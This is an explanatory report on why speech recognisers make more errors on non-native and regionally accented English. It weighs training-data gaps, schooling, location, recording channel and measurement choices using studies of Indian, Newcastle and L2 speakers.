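# Speech recognition for non-native and regionally accented English in low-resource settings: the effects of accent, education, location and recording device

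## How speech recognition is scored and which speakers are affected

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos and talk to voice assistants. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) lists TOEIC, TOEFL and IELTS among the English exams that use ASR in their speaking sections.

Studies going back to the late 1990s, which McGuire reviews, have repeatedly found that speech recognition software makes more errors on foreign and regional accents. Researchers agree much less about the cause. A speaker with an unfamiliar accent may also have had less schooling, live far from a city and talk into a cheap phone, and any of these could raise the error rate. The way researchers gathered the recordings could also raise it.

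### From sound to text

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and a recogniser first cuts these measurements into short, overlapping slices. In Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, each slice covers 25 milliseconds and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). An average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or about 25 slices. For each slice, the software computes how much energy the sound carries in each of 128 frequency bands. The network's encoder then turns the slices into a shorter sequence of numerical summaries.

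Another part, the decoder, writes the text one piece at a time, a piece being a letter or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the audio and the text so far. With X for the audio and y₁ to yₙ for the pieces of text, the probability of a whole transcript is

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

X appears in every factor and provides the evidence from the sound. The earlier pieces of text make some words likelier than others after "please send". "Two" and "to" sound the same when a speaker pronounces both in full, so only the surrounding words can distinguish them. Because "to" is a likely word after "please send", a system can write "please send to hundred rupees".

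Older systems used separate models for sound and language. Given audio X, they searched for the word sequence Y that maximised P(X|Y) × P(Y), where the acoustic model supplied the first term and the language model the second. An engineer could add a village name to the vocabulary and give it a probability. According to *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), this simple edit no longer works because an end-to-end network, which goes from audio to text in a single model, learns the language implicitly from transcribed speech. Developers can still attach a separate language model, but Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, note that researchers often evaluate modern systems without one. If a community is missing from the transcribed recordings, the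 system may therefore learn neither its pronunciation nor its names and turns of phrase.

The newest designs add a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. In the design that *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) describes, an adapter merges every few encoder outputs into one "speech token", and the language model receives these tokens before the text it generates. All these types remain in use. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts current recognisers by how much language knowledge they build in, from systems that map audio straight to characters with no language model, through Whisper, to those that use a pretrained language model as the decoder.

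Predicting likely words helps a speech recogniser most when the sound is poor, but those predictions can also override the sound. In one Indian-accented recording that Ginjala and colleagues tested, the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys". Whisper large-v3 replaced this with a fluent, more ordinary sentence, "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

### Counting the errors

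To score a recogniser, researchers need a reference transcript, the text they treat as correct. A program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest edits. It then counts substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another, deletions (D), where a word is missing, and insertions (I), where the output has a word too many. Word error rate (WER) divides the total by N, the number of words in the reference:

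WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a customer dictates a payment:

| Reference | please | send | two | hundred | rupees | to | my | sister's | account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | send | **to** | hundred | rupees | to | my | **sister** | account |

Two substitutions in nine words give a WER of 2/9, or 22%. The garbled amount and the lost possessive carry the same weight.

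Formatting alone can raise WER by as much. If the recogniser had written "please send 200 rupees to my sister's account", it would have made no mistake, but scoring that output against the same reference would count one substitution and one deletion, again giving a WER of 22%. Before counting errors, evaluators therefore normalise both texts by spelling out numbers, expanding contractions, unifying British and American spelling and often dropping "um" and "uh". Teams with different normalisation rules can publish different WERs for the same output.

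Insertions add errors without adding words to the reference, so WER can exceed 100%. Ginjala and colleagues report a case in which Whisper replaced a ten-word sentence with the phrase "the 1st day of", repeated. Three repetitions make twelve errors against ten reference words, a WER of 120%. Morris, Maier and Green (2004) introduced match error rate (MER) in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*. MER adds the insertions to the denominator, (S + D + I) / (N + I), so it never exceeds 100%. McGuire reports MER where most researchers report WER, and the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

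The reference can also be wrong. For read speech, researchers can use the text that speakers read aloud as the reference. Spontaneous speech needs a human transcriber, and transcribers differ. McGuire recounts an experiment in which professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on two sets of American telephone conversations. Many recognisers also leave out disfluencies, such as hesitations and repeated words, to make the text readable. If the reference keeps them, each "um" or repeated "the" that the recogniser omits counts as a deletion. This affects second-language speakers more, because they tend to pause, repeat and restart more while they plan a sentence.

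A WER means little unless we know what kind of speech was tested. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures for American English from around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The audiobook recordings come from LibriSpeech, the usual benchmark, and the nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested in 2026 all scored between 1.5% and 3.5% on its clean test portion. LibriSpeech's creators chose the clean portion by running a recogniser on every speaker and keeping roughly the half with the lower error rates, whose accents were also closer to American English. Comparing an accented group with LibriSpeech clean therefore means comparing it with speakers selected for their low error rates.

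### Whose English is low-resource

L1 speakers of English have it as their first language, while L2 speakers learned it later. Both have regional accents, which are pronunciation patterns that belong to a place. A Glaswegian who speaks only English has a regional accent, and so does someone from Chennai whose first language is Tamil. The Chennai speaker's accent differs from that of a Hindi speaker in Delhi. *Svarah* (Javed, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimate of about 130 million English speakers in India, and the country's regional languages shape their accents.

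Engineers usually call a language low-resource when little transcribed speech exists for it. English has plenty. OpenAI trained the second version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, most of it English. How much this helps a particular speaker depends on how much of the audio resembles their own speech. In this report, a low-resource setting is a place or community with little transcribed local speech and often with cheap phones and weak connections.

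Schools, offices and public services in Nepal use English widely, but Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that earlier speech recognition work there dealt with the Nepali language, while collections of accented English left Nepali speakers out or drew them from India. Rural India has a similar problem, although the country's English-speaking population is much larger. Javed and colleagues note that some of the existing Indian English recordings are of professors at leading institutes lecturing on science and engineering. A farmer asking about a pension claim is a different kind of speaker and uses different vocabulary.

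### What the channel does to the signal

The recording channel is everything between the mouth and the recogniser: microphone, room, compression, network. Two measurements describe much of its effect.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how much stronger the speech is than the background sound, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, where power is the average of the squared pressure measurements. At 10 decibels it has ten times the power, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. The scale is logarithmic, so each drop of 10 decibels divides the ratio of speech power to noise power by ten.

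Bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a recording or phone line preserves. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that a device must measure a wave at least twice per cycle to register it, so a recording can't contain frequencies above half its sampling rate. Microphone recordings are commonly sampled at 16 kHz (16,000 measurements a second), which captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone speech is normally sampled at 8 kHz, which captures frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. The International Telecommunication Union (2000), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, defines the telephone band more narrowly, as 300 to 3,400 Hz. Much of the hiss in an "s" is above 3,400 Hz, so telephone speech loses it.

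Converting a telephone recording to 16 kHz does not restore the upper frequencies lost in the call. The price of the handset does not determine whether they are lost, because an app on a cheap phone may record at 16 kHz, while an ordinary narrowband call removes them even on an expensive phone.

### Four explanations for one missing "s"

Researchers have offered four explanations for the gap in recognition accuracy between accents: accents missing from the training data, differences in schooling and location, the recording channel, and how researchers collect speech. Any of these could explain the missing possessive in "my sister account".

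The speaker may have said "sister's", but with a final consonant unlike those in the training recordings. If so, the error occurred because the training data lacked that accent, and further training on similar voices should reduce such errors.

Perhaps the speaker said "sister account", as people with little formal English sometimes do, and the decoder output a phrase close to the audio while the transcriber corrected the grammar. Schooling and location affect grammar, vocabulary, pace and how easily someone reads a prompt from a screen. Two people with the same accent could still differ in all of these, so a recogniser trained on many recordings of that accent might still do worse for one of them.

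The speaker may also have pronounced the word in a way the recogniser could transcribe correctly, but traffic noise could have covered the consonant, or a narrowband call could have removed most of its energy. A better microphone or connection would then help, and more accented training data might do little.

The recogniser may also have been right. If the speaker read "sister's" from a screen but dropped the ending, the software transcribed the speech correctly, but the researchers would still have counted an error because they scored its output against the screen text. Researchers' choices about whom to recruit, what to have people read and whether to discard noisy recordings can also widen or narrow a measured gap, even when the recogniser stays the same.

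These explanations do not exclude each other. A single gap in WER may contain some of each, and the dispute is mostly about proportions.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The groups overlap. People without internet access are more likely to be poorer, less educated and rural, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025 Overview Report* by GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. GSMA's *trends in mobile internet connectivity* reports that many people in low- and middle-income countries still rely on basic phones, 3G smartphones or shared devices.

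*Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025), from India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation, reports that among phone owners aged 15 and over, 79.2% of rural men and 75.6% of rural women had a smartphone, compared with 89.4% of urban men and 86.2% of urban women. The difference is larger when people who don't own a phone are included. Only 48.4% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 90.0% of urban men, so about 37% of all rural women and 80% of all urban men had a smartphone.

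Such overlaps produce confounding. If two groups differ in a second factor that also affects errors, the raw gap between them cannot be attributed to the first. Suppose a hypothetical recogniser has a WER of 10% on good phones and 30% on bad ones, and schooling makes no difference. If a fifth of graduates and four fifths of people with only primary schooling use bad phones, the average WER is 14% for graduates and 26% for the others. A researcher who recorded schooling but not phones would report a 12-point schooling gap, even though there is no gap between people who use the same kind of phone.

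Location and device type are less closely linked in some groups than in others. Among Indian phone owners aged 15 to 29, the ministry found that 95.5% in rural areas and 97.6% in cities had smartphones. A study of young adults could therefore compare village and city speakers with much less difference in device type, though two smartphones can still have very different microphones.

Much of the direct evidence on schooling, location and device comes from tests of Indian languages, not English. The findings about phones probably apply fairly well to English, because a narrowband call removes the same frequencies whatever language the caller speaks. The findings about schooling are riskier to transfer, because a Hindi speaker who left school early still speaks Hindi as a first language, whereas many Indians learn English only at school.

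## The case that accents missing from training data cause the gap

A speech recogniser learns which sounds go with which words from its training recordings. If few of the voices in those recordings resemble a particular speaker's, some of the speaker's words will sound more like other words in the recordings, and the recogniser will tend to write those instead. If this is the main cause of the gap, two people with the same accent should get similar error rates whatever their schooling or wherever they live. The recogniser should also do well on an accent with plenty of training data, even one very different from American English.

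### How an accent becomes a wrong word

People who learn English after another language carry some of their first language's sounds into it. Vietnamese and Thai lack the contrast between the vowels of "ship" and "sheep", so their speakers may pronounce the two words alike. Japanese syllables mostly have one consonant followed by one vowel, so a speaker may drop a consonant from the end of "sixth" or add a vowel. Mandarin distinguishes pairs of consonants by a puff of air where English relies on vibration of the vocal cords, so a speaker's "bag" can sound close to "back".

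Speakers also carry the rhythm of their first language into English. English speakers lengthen stressed syllables and shorten the rest, so words like "of" and "to" have hardly any vowel. Many other languages give syllables more equal weight, and someone who speaks English with that rhythm pronounces the small words in full. A recogniser trained mostly on the shortened versions may transcribe a full one as a longer word or as two words.

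Regional accents of L1 English can differ from the training voices in the same ways. In Newcastle upon Tyne, in north-east England, some people pronounce "bikes" with a vowel that a recogniser can take for the one in "backs". Suppose a speaker there says "they left their bikes against the wall". In the older design, with its separate acoustic and language models, the odds between the two words are a product of the evidence from the sound and the evidence from the context:

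P(bikes | X) / P(backs | X) = [P(X | bikes) / P(X | backs)] × [P(bikes) / P(backs)]

Suppose that, based on the training recordings, this sound is ten times as likely to be "backs" as "bikes", while the surrounding words make "bikes" five times as likely as "backs". The odds of "bikes" against "backs" are then 1/10 × 5, or 1/2, so the software writes "backs". If the developers had added enough Newcastle speech to make the sound equally likely for both words, the odds would be 1 × 5, and the software would write "bikes". End-to-end networks do not calculate the two factors separately, but they weigh sound against context in much the same way.

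Extra recordings can't fix every such error. Many people in the north of England pronounce "putt" and "put" identically, and for them the sound ratio stays at 1 however much northern speech the developers collect. Human listeners and machines can then tell the words apart only by context. Missing training data therefore better explains errors on sounds that a speaker replaces than errors on sounds that a speaker merges.

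### Errors that follow the first language

If accents cause the errors, a speech recognizer should make different kinds of errors for speakers of different first languages, and a linguist should be able to predict some of them. Choe, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on Otter, a commercial transcription service, in *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes*. They used 1,227 recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection in which every speaker reads the same 77-word passage at a table in a quiet room, 8 to 10 inches from the microphone. Wording and recording conditions therefore differ little between the groups. Otter claimed to support half of the 22 varieties of English tested.

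The team converted word errors into sound errors by looking up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and comparing the entries sound by sound. Writing "asked" for "ask" counts as one wrong sound, and leaving out "ask" counts as three. This gave them 2,382 consonant substitutions.

The team coded ten of the first languages, including Japanese, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Arabic, as allowing no consonant clusters at either end of a syllable. Speakers of these languages had about 0.43 more cluster errors each than the average across language types (p = 0.002). The team grouped English, German and Swiss German together because their consonants work alike, and speakers of these languages had about 0.40 fewer errors than average on confusions such as "bag" and "back". Mandarin and Cantonese speakers had the most of these errors, but that result was not statistically significant. Each effect is less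 than half an error per reading, so these effects explain the pattern of the errors better than the size of the gap.

The vowel errors were concentrated where a speaker's first language makes fewer distinctions than English. Otter transcribed a Vietnamese speaker's "thick slabs" as "techs lab", replacing the vowel of "thick" with one that Vietnamese has. The vowel evidence is less clear than the consonant evidence, because American English speakers' errors fell in the same broad region as those of French, Italian, German and Cantonese speakers.

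*Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes* (Chan, Choe and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, compared Otter's overall error rates across 24 varieties of English, 21 of them non-native. According to Choe and colleagues, the varieties that Otter claimed to support had lower WERs, which fits the missing-data explanation. But speakers of tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes one word from another, did worse even allowing for that difference. This could mean that a system needs more examples of an accent to recognise it well when that accent is further from most of the training data. It could also mean that "supported" is a poor measure of hours of training speech, since a company can list an accent as supported after training on very little of it.

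O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, come closer to linking errors with the training data. They found that pronunciations rare or absent in the training data lead to misrecognition, consistently across speakers who share a first language. They suggest collecting those pronunciations for further training.

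### Newcastle, where English is the first language

Second-language speakers differ from native speakers in more than accent. They may also hesitate more, know fewer words or misread a prompt. Most of these differences don't apply to speakers of Newcastle English, who grew up speaking English.

Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, used interviews from a collection of spontaneous Tyneside speech that human annotators had already transcribed, including dialect words. They compared four recognisers on a sample and chose the one with the fewest errors, a commercial system from Rev AI, which they set to UK English. Its WER on the full collection was still 31.95%. Two people trained in phonetics then checked the output for 83 speakers against the audio and recorded 3,005 errors that they could trace to a feature of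 the dialect.

Pronunciation accounted for 60.8% of these, local vocabulary and place names for 19.6%, and grammar for 7.8%. In another 9.8%, the software had replaced a dialect form with the standard one, such as "my life" for "me life". The rest were spelling differences and lost plural endings. Many of the pronunciation errors follow directly from the local sounds:

| Newcastle feature | What the speaker said | What the software wrote |
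|---|---|---|
| Different vowel in words like "price" | reminded, mind, bikes | remained, mean, backs |
| Same vowel in "foot" and "strut" | gun, cut | good, could |
| Flatter vowel in words like "face" | failed, sale | field, seal |
| "p", "t" or "k" partly replaced by a catch in the throat | bottom, Saturday | bump, Sunday |
| "me" for "my" | me own | New Orleans |

"New Orleans" is a clear case of likely words overriding the sound. The software also wrote "see" for "say" 36 times and "say" for "see" 17 times. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such lopsided mistakes, but a shift in the vowels of both words would. Context helps little with short answers, and the most frequent vocabulary error was "aye", the local word for "yes".

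Serditova and Tang also measured how 12 speakers pronounced the vowels in "face" and "goat". In southern standard English the tongue glides during both vowels. An older woman with only one error on these vowels had pronounced glides, while a man with 15 errors and a woman with 12 had the local versions, which drift towards the centre of the mouth. However, of two women with similar backgrounds and broadly similar glides, one had five errors and the other had one. The speakers were chosen because they had many, few or middling errors, and there were only 12 of them, so the measurements illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much of the error rate it explains.

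The 60.8% also needs care because the annotators left out errors from background noise and overlapping speech, and any error they couldn't confidently link to the dialect. Pronunciation therefore accounts for most of the dialect errors, but its share of the whole 31.95% is unknown. The annotators also found 39 cases in which the software dropped a final "s", as in "flat" for "flats". They found no dialect feature that explained these and suspected background noise or audio filtering.

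Socioeconomic status did not significantly predict the number of errors in Newcastle. But the groups were uneven, and Serditova and Tang warn that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

### Svarah and the breadth of training data

This evidence doesn't show how much Vietnamese-accented or Newcastle speech Otter and Rev AI were trained on, because the companies don't publish that. Researchers know more about how open-source models were trained, so the Indian English test Svarah is still useful even though it is three years old.

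Javed and colleagues recorded 117 speakers in 65 districts of India, with 19 first languages from four language families. The 9.6 hours of audio comprise 1.4 hours of reading aloud, 6.4 hours of unscripted answers to questions and 1.7 hours of everyday requests such as ordering groceries. All the speakers were fluent in English and had at least a first degree. For comparison, the team ran the same recognisers on L1 speakers from the Speech Accent Archive and on the clean part of LibriSpeech. These are some of the WERs, in per cent:

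| Recogniser | Transcribed English in training | Svarah | L1 speakers, Speech Accent Archive | LibriSpeech clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 438,000 hours from the web | 7.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Whisper base | 438,000 hours from the web | 13.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| NVIDIA Conformer | 24,500 hours from 11 sources | 14.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 960 hours of LibriSpeech | 24.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
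| WavLM large | 100 hours of LibriSpeech | 33.7 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

Whisper large made more than four times as many errors on the Indian speakers as on the L1 speakers. Comparing models gives stronger evidence that missing accents cause the gap. Wav2Vec2 had a lower error rate than Whisper large on LibriSpeech (1.8% against 2.7%), but made more than three times as many errors on Svarah. LibriSpeech has no speakers living in India, so Wav2Vec2, which learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech alone, had little chance to learn their accents. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Whisper base has only 74 million parameters to Wav2Vec2's 317 million and still made far fewer errors on Svarah.

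Whisper's training audio differs from LibriSpeech in more than accent. It comes from the web and includes noise, cheap microphones and casual speech, so it would also prepare a model for speech recorded on phones around India. The Svarah speakers recorded themselves through an Android app, while the L1 speakers read one passage in a quiet room. Restricting Svarah to its read speech lowers Whisper large's WER only from 7.2% to 6.2%, so the unscripted answers don't account for the gap. But the recording conditions still differ, so broad training data may be helping with those as well as with accent.

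Error rates also varied with the speaker's first language. Whisper large had its lowest WER, 4.5%, for Maithili speakers, followed by 5.3% for both Hindi and Tamil speakers. Its WER was 9.8% for Nepali speakers, 10.1% for Assamese speakers and 11.6% for Bodo speakers. Wav2Vec2 ranged from 17.8% for Tamil speakers to 34.4% for Nepali speakers. Javed and colleagues point out that Assamese, Bodo and Nepali are low-resource languages of the north-east, and that the open-source models tend to do poorly on the same accents.

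Distance from English doesn't explain this ranking. Hindi is distantly related to English and Tamil is unrelated, yet Whisper did equally well with speakers of both. Malayalam, a close relative of Tamil, came out at 8.1%. Tone doesn't explain it either, because Bodo and Punjabi are both tonal and Punjabi speakers had a below-average 6.7%. A shortage of English recordings from the north-east would fit better, but nobody has counted how many hours of Assamese-accented English Whisper was trained on. The groups are also small. The paper gives three to five speakers per language, which can't add up to its total of 117, and even the true average is only about six. With so few people, one noisy phone or hesitant speaker can shift a group's score.

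The commercial systems gave stranger results. Microsoft's Azure, set to US English, had a WER of 20.9% on Svarah and 24.2% on the L1 speakers. Its Indian English version did no better on Svarah (21.3%) and worse on the L1 speakers (30.1%). Google's results were closer to what one would expect if each version had been trained on speech from its own region. The US version had a WER of 30.0% on Svarah and 16.8% on the L1 speakers, while the Indian version had 20.7% on Svarah and 63.7% on the L1 speakers.

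Google's and Azure's scores are best left out of the argument on either side, even though Google's seem to support the missing-data explanation strongly. The L1 figures for both services look wrong. One service got a quarter of a clearly read passage wrong and the other nearly two thirds, while every open-source model except WavLM transcribed the same L1 recordings with a WER of 3.2% or less. Some other problem probably caused the commercial services' errors, perhaps in how they handled the files. Javed and colleagues say they can't explain the Azure result without knowing how Microsoft built the system.

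### The same sentences from different speakers

A fairer comparison has L1 and L2 speakers read the same text under similar conditions. The widely used L2-ARCTIC collection allows this. Its 24 speakers, whose first languages are Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese, read sentences that mostly native speakers had read for an earlier collection, CMU-ARCTIC.

McGuire tested five recent recognisers on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of non-native English speech. The lowest average match error rate on the read sentences was 5.4%. On spontaneous speech from the same collection, Rev AI's system did best, at 6.3%. The same company's recogniser had a WER of nearly 32% on native English speakers from Newcastle. The two measures differ, and the Newcastle recordings were interviews, which are harder to transcribe than short narratives recorded in a controlled setting, so the figures don't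 prove that a Newcastle accent is harder to recognise than a Korean one. But they suggest that the gap isn't simply between native and non-native speakers.

*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) tested ten models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft on several collections of L1 and L2 English. NVIDIA's Canary-1B had a WER of 2.4% on CMU-ARCTIC (L1) and 7.1% on L2-ARCTIC, while Microsoft's Phi-4 had 1.7% and 7.8%. Although the two collections have matched wording and controlled recordings, these two models still made roughly three to five times as many errors on L2 speech. The true gap may be a little larger, since a few of the CMU-ARCTIC speakers are not native speakers.

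Roll and Graham put most weight on what happens as models improve. They measure the relative gap, which is the L2 error rate minus the L1 error rate, divided by the L1 error rate. For the smallest Whisper model it was 244%, and for Whisper medium it was 504%. They conclude that progress for native speakers makes the disparity worse. Their figures for the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same passage, show what lies behind this:

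| Model | L1 WER | L2 WER | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 231% |
| Whisper large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 367% |

The larger model made nearly eight fewer errors per hundred words for L2 speakers and fewer than three fewer for L1 speakers, so the absolute gap narrowed. The relative gap widened because the L1 error rate fell almost to zero. For someone dictating a message, the number of errors left to correct matters more than how many times higher their error rate is than another speaker's.

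The ratio is still some evidence about causes. OpenAI trained the original Whisper models of different sizes on the same audio, so the larger ones had no extra accented speech to learn from. If most of that audio came from L1 speakers, a larger model could learn more about L1 speech, and errors would fall faster for L1 speakers than for L2 speakers. The figures fit this, but the readers' own slips could also explain them. A WER of 4.2% on a 77-word passage is about three errors, and some of these may be slips that a larger model would not remove.

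First language mattered here too. Canary-1B had a WER of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages and 5.5% for speakers of languages that, like English, use stress. Roll and Graham suggest that speakers carry habits of pitch and rhythm from their first language into English. The difference agrees with the earlier result for Otter, although their chart covers 21 speakers of tonal languages, 79 speakers of stress languages and only five native English speakers.

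Some of Roll and Graham's other results suggest that accent doesn't explain the whole gap. Whisper large had a WER of 4.2% for L2 speakers in the Speech Accent Archive, 12.8% for learners using an online practice platform and 13.9% for learners in formal assessments. These differences among L2 speakers are larger than the gap between L1 and L2 readers of the same passage. In Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection that people record on their own devices, L1 and L2 speakers had nearly identical error rates for most of the models tested. Roll and Graham suspect that the mixed recording conditions hide the usual gap. If so, the effect of recording conditions must outweigh the effect of accent.

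### Eleven accents on one phone

Most people use speech recognition on a phone, where they cannot choose a research model. Soria, Nodari and Calamai (2025), in *Assessing Smartphone Speech Recognition Across Diverse English Accents*, tested dictation on an iPhone 13 in March 2024. They used recordings of one man and one woman for each of eleven accents reading a 74-word passage, and played them to the phone through a computer's speakers. They ran each recording three times on each of the phone's nine regional settings for English, producing 594 transcriptions.

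The Japanese setting failed with every accent, and the published averages match the detailed results only without that setting. The figures below are word error rates in per cent for five of the accents.

| Speakers' accent | US setting | UK setting | Indian setting | Average of eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1.58 | 2.07 | 8.58 | 3.96 |
| Indian | 8.13 | 9.23 | 7.90 | 8.35 |
| Nigerian | 9.72 | 7.68 | 31.07 | 15.24 |
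| British | 14.20 | 16.92 | 44.62 | 23.72 |
| Bosnian | 31.30 | 16.02 | 23.43 | 28.53 |

American speakers did best overall and Bosnian speakers did worst. Indian speakers had fewer errors than American speakers only on the Indian setting, as one would expect if Apple had trained that setting on more Indian voices. Soria and colleagues attribute the good results for American and Indian English partly to plentiful training data and partly to the commercial value of those markets.

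The British results don't fit this account well. Standard British English is hardly a neglected accent, yet on the UK setting its speakers had more errors than Nigerian or Indian speakers, and the setting worked eight times better for Americans than for the British. Apple may have trained its UK setting mostly on American speech, but it is at least as likely that one of the two British recordings was unusually difficult. With only two speakers per accent, the study can't separate the effect of accent from differences between individuals, and Soria and colleagues ran no significance tests for that reason. The study shows that error rates on an ordinary phone can differ several-fold between people speaking the same text, but the ranking of accents could easily change with other speakers.

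### Professors with high error rates

If poor schooling caused the gap, the gap should be smaller among people with a great deal of schooling in English. Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates*, provide a rough test using 9,860 recorded lectures in English, totalling 8,740 hours, by 332 Indian academics at leading institutions such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. They compared the published transcripts with YouTube's automatic captions and the output of Whisper base, one of the smaller Whisper models.

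Even for these speakers, Whisper's median WER was 11.8%. Both systems did best with lecturers from northern India and worst with those from the south. YouTube's median WER was 13.6% for the north, 14.2% for the east, 14.4% for the west and 15.4% for the south. Whisper's was 10.8% for the north and 12.4% for the south. Rai and colleagues link the difference to accent, citing earlier research on how Hindi, Bengali and Tamil speakers stress syllables in English.

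Automatic transcripts of slower speakers had more errors. YouTube's median WER was 15.3% for the slowest third of lectures and 13.9% for the fastest third, and most of the difference came from words that the captions added. Rai and colleagues suggest that L1 speakers talk faster, so fast lectures are closer to the systems' training data, while drawn-out syllables lead the software to add words. That would fit the rhythm part of the mechanism, but the way the team measured speaking rate could produce the same pattern even if accent had no effect. They divided the number of words in the human transcript by the length of the lecture. If a transcriber skipped some words, the lecture would look slower than it was, and each skipped word that the software transcribed correctly would count as an insertion error.

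These results support accent over schooling as the explanation because schooling hardly varies among the speakers. A professor of engineering in Chennai and another in Delhi have both spent decades reading, writing and teaching in English. A difference in accent can explain why a recogniser makes more errors on one professor's speech than the other's, but a lack of education can't. Vocabulary and reading from a prompt are also unlikely explanations, since the professors were lecturing on their own subjects.

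The regional gap is small, however, at 1.8 percentage points for YouTube. The lecture's subject made a bigger difference, with YouTube's average WER at 20% for computer science and 12% for nanotechnology. If southern lecturers taught more of the difficult subjects, that would explain some of the regional gap. The team also noticed that the longest-serving lecturers often wrote on blackboards, which adds noise. YouTube and Whisper tended to have high error rates on the same lectures, with a correlation of 0.81. A hard accent would produce that pattern, but so would a bad recording, a difficult subject or a careless transcript.

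The statistical tests also treat each lecture as a separate piece of evidence, although each lecturer gave about 30 of them. Thirty lectures by one person with an unusual voice provide little evidence about how people in that region speak. Only 8.4% of the lecturers, about 28 people, came from the west of India, so a handful of them could shift that group's result, and it could still appear highly statistically significant.

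Rai and colleagues report no disparity by caste in their abstract. This would support the accent explanation, because caste in India is closely tied to wealth and access to schooling but need not affect how someone pronounces English. In the detailed results, any caste difference is small and favours the disadvantaged group. For YouTube, lecturers from the historically disadvantaged castes that qualify for reserved places had a median WER of 13.8%, against 14.6% for the rest, a statistically significant difference. For Whisper, the figures were 11.4% and 11.9%. Rai and colleagues call the Whisper difference not significant, but they report a larger test statistic for it than for YouTube's, so it should have passed the same threshold.

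Even that is uncertain, because nobody asked the lecturers their caste. The team used software that guesses it from a person's name, and when they checked 50 of the guesses by hand, 80% were right. Labelling every lecturer "unreserved" would be about as accurate. Rai and colleagues cite a figure that only 21% of lecturers in Indian higher education come from reserved castes, so that label would be right about 79% of the time.

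Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between groups by mixing them. Suppose a fifth of the people in each labelled group belong in the other, and the true average error rates are A and B. The measured averages are then 0.8A + 0.2B and 0.8B + 0.2A, so the measured gap is 0.6(A − B), two fifths smaller than the real one. A small measured difference between castes is therefore weak evidence that the real difference is small.

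The choice of speakers also limits the conclusion. Professors at the Indian Institutes of Technology have all passed through some of the most competitive education in the country, whatever their caste or region. Comparing them can show that error rates vary even without differences in schooling, but not how much schooling matters for someone who left school at twelve and learned English from customers.

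## The case that schooling and location matter beyond accent

Two Tamil speakers from the same street in Chennai may pronounce "account" identically even if one has a degree taught in English and the other left school at twelve. If differences in fluency and grammar cause errors, a recogniser should do worse for the second speaker even after training on a lot of Tamil-accented English from graduates. Many of the extra errors should be words that the software adds, drops or replaces with more standard English, not just confusions between similar sounds.

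Location could matter in similar ways, because villages and cities differ in vocabulary, in how much English people hear and in which local language they mix with it. But accents also vary by place, so a difference in recognition accuracy between two districts is evidence that location matters beyond accent only if something other than accent causes it.

### How less schooling could produce errors

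People who learn English mainly at school usually get less practice if they leave early. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025) show how much practice could matter. They tested Whisper-small on recordings of L2 English learners graded on the CEFR, a European scale of language ability. Its WER was nearly 17% for learners at A2, who can manage simple everyday exchanges, and under 8% for those at C1, who can speak fluently about complex subjects. Substitutions made up only 46% of its errors. The rest were added or missing words, which Sun and colleagues link to pauses, hesitations and fillers.

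A2 learners probably also have stronger accents, since examiners usually consider pronunciation, so the difference between the levels is not all due to fluency. Training Whisper further on this learner speech lowered average WER from 10.2% to 9.2% but raised it by about a fifth for the A2 group. Most of the words added in transcripts of the A2 development recordings were a stray "and". More L2 speech in training therefore doesn't automatically help the least fluent speakers. However, A2 learners contributed only 2.7% of the words in the collection, so a shortage of similar voices could still explain their results.

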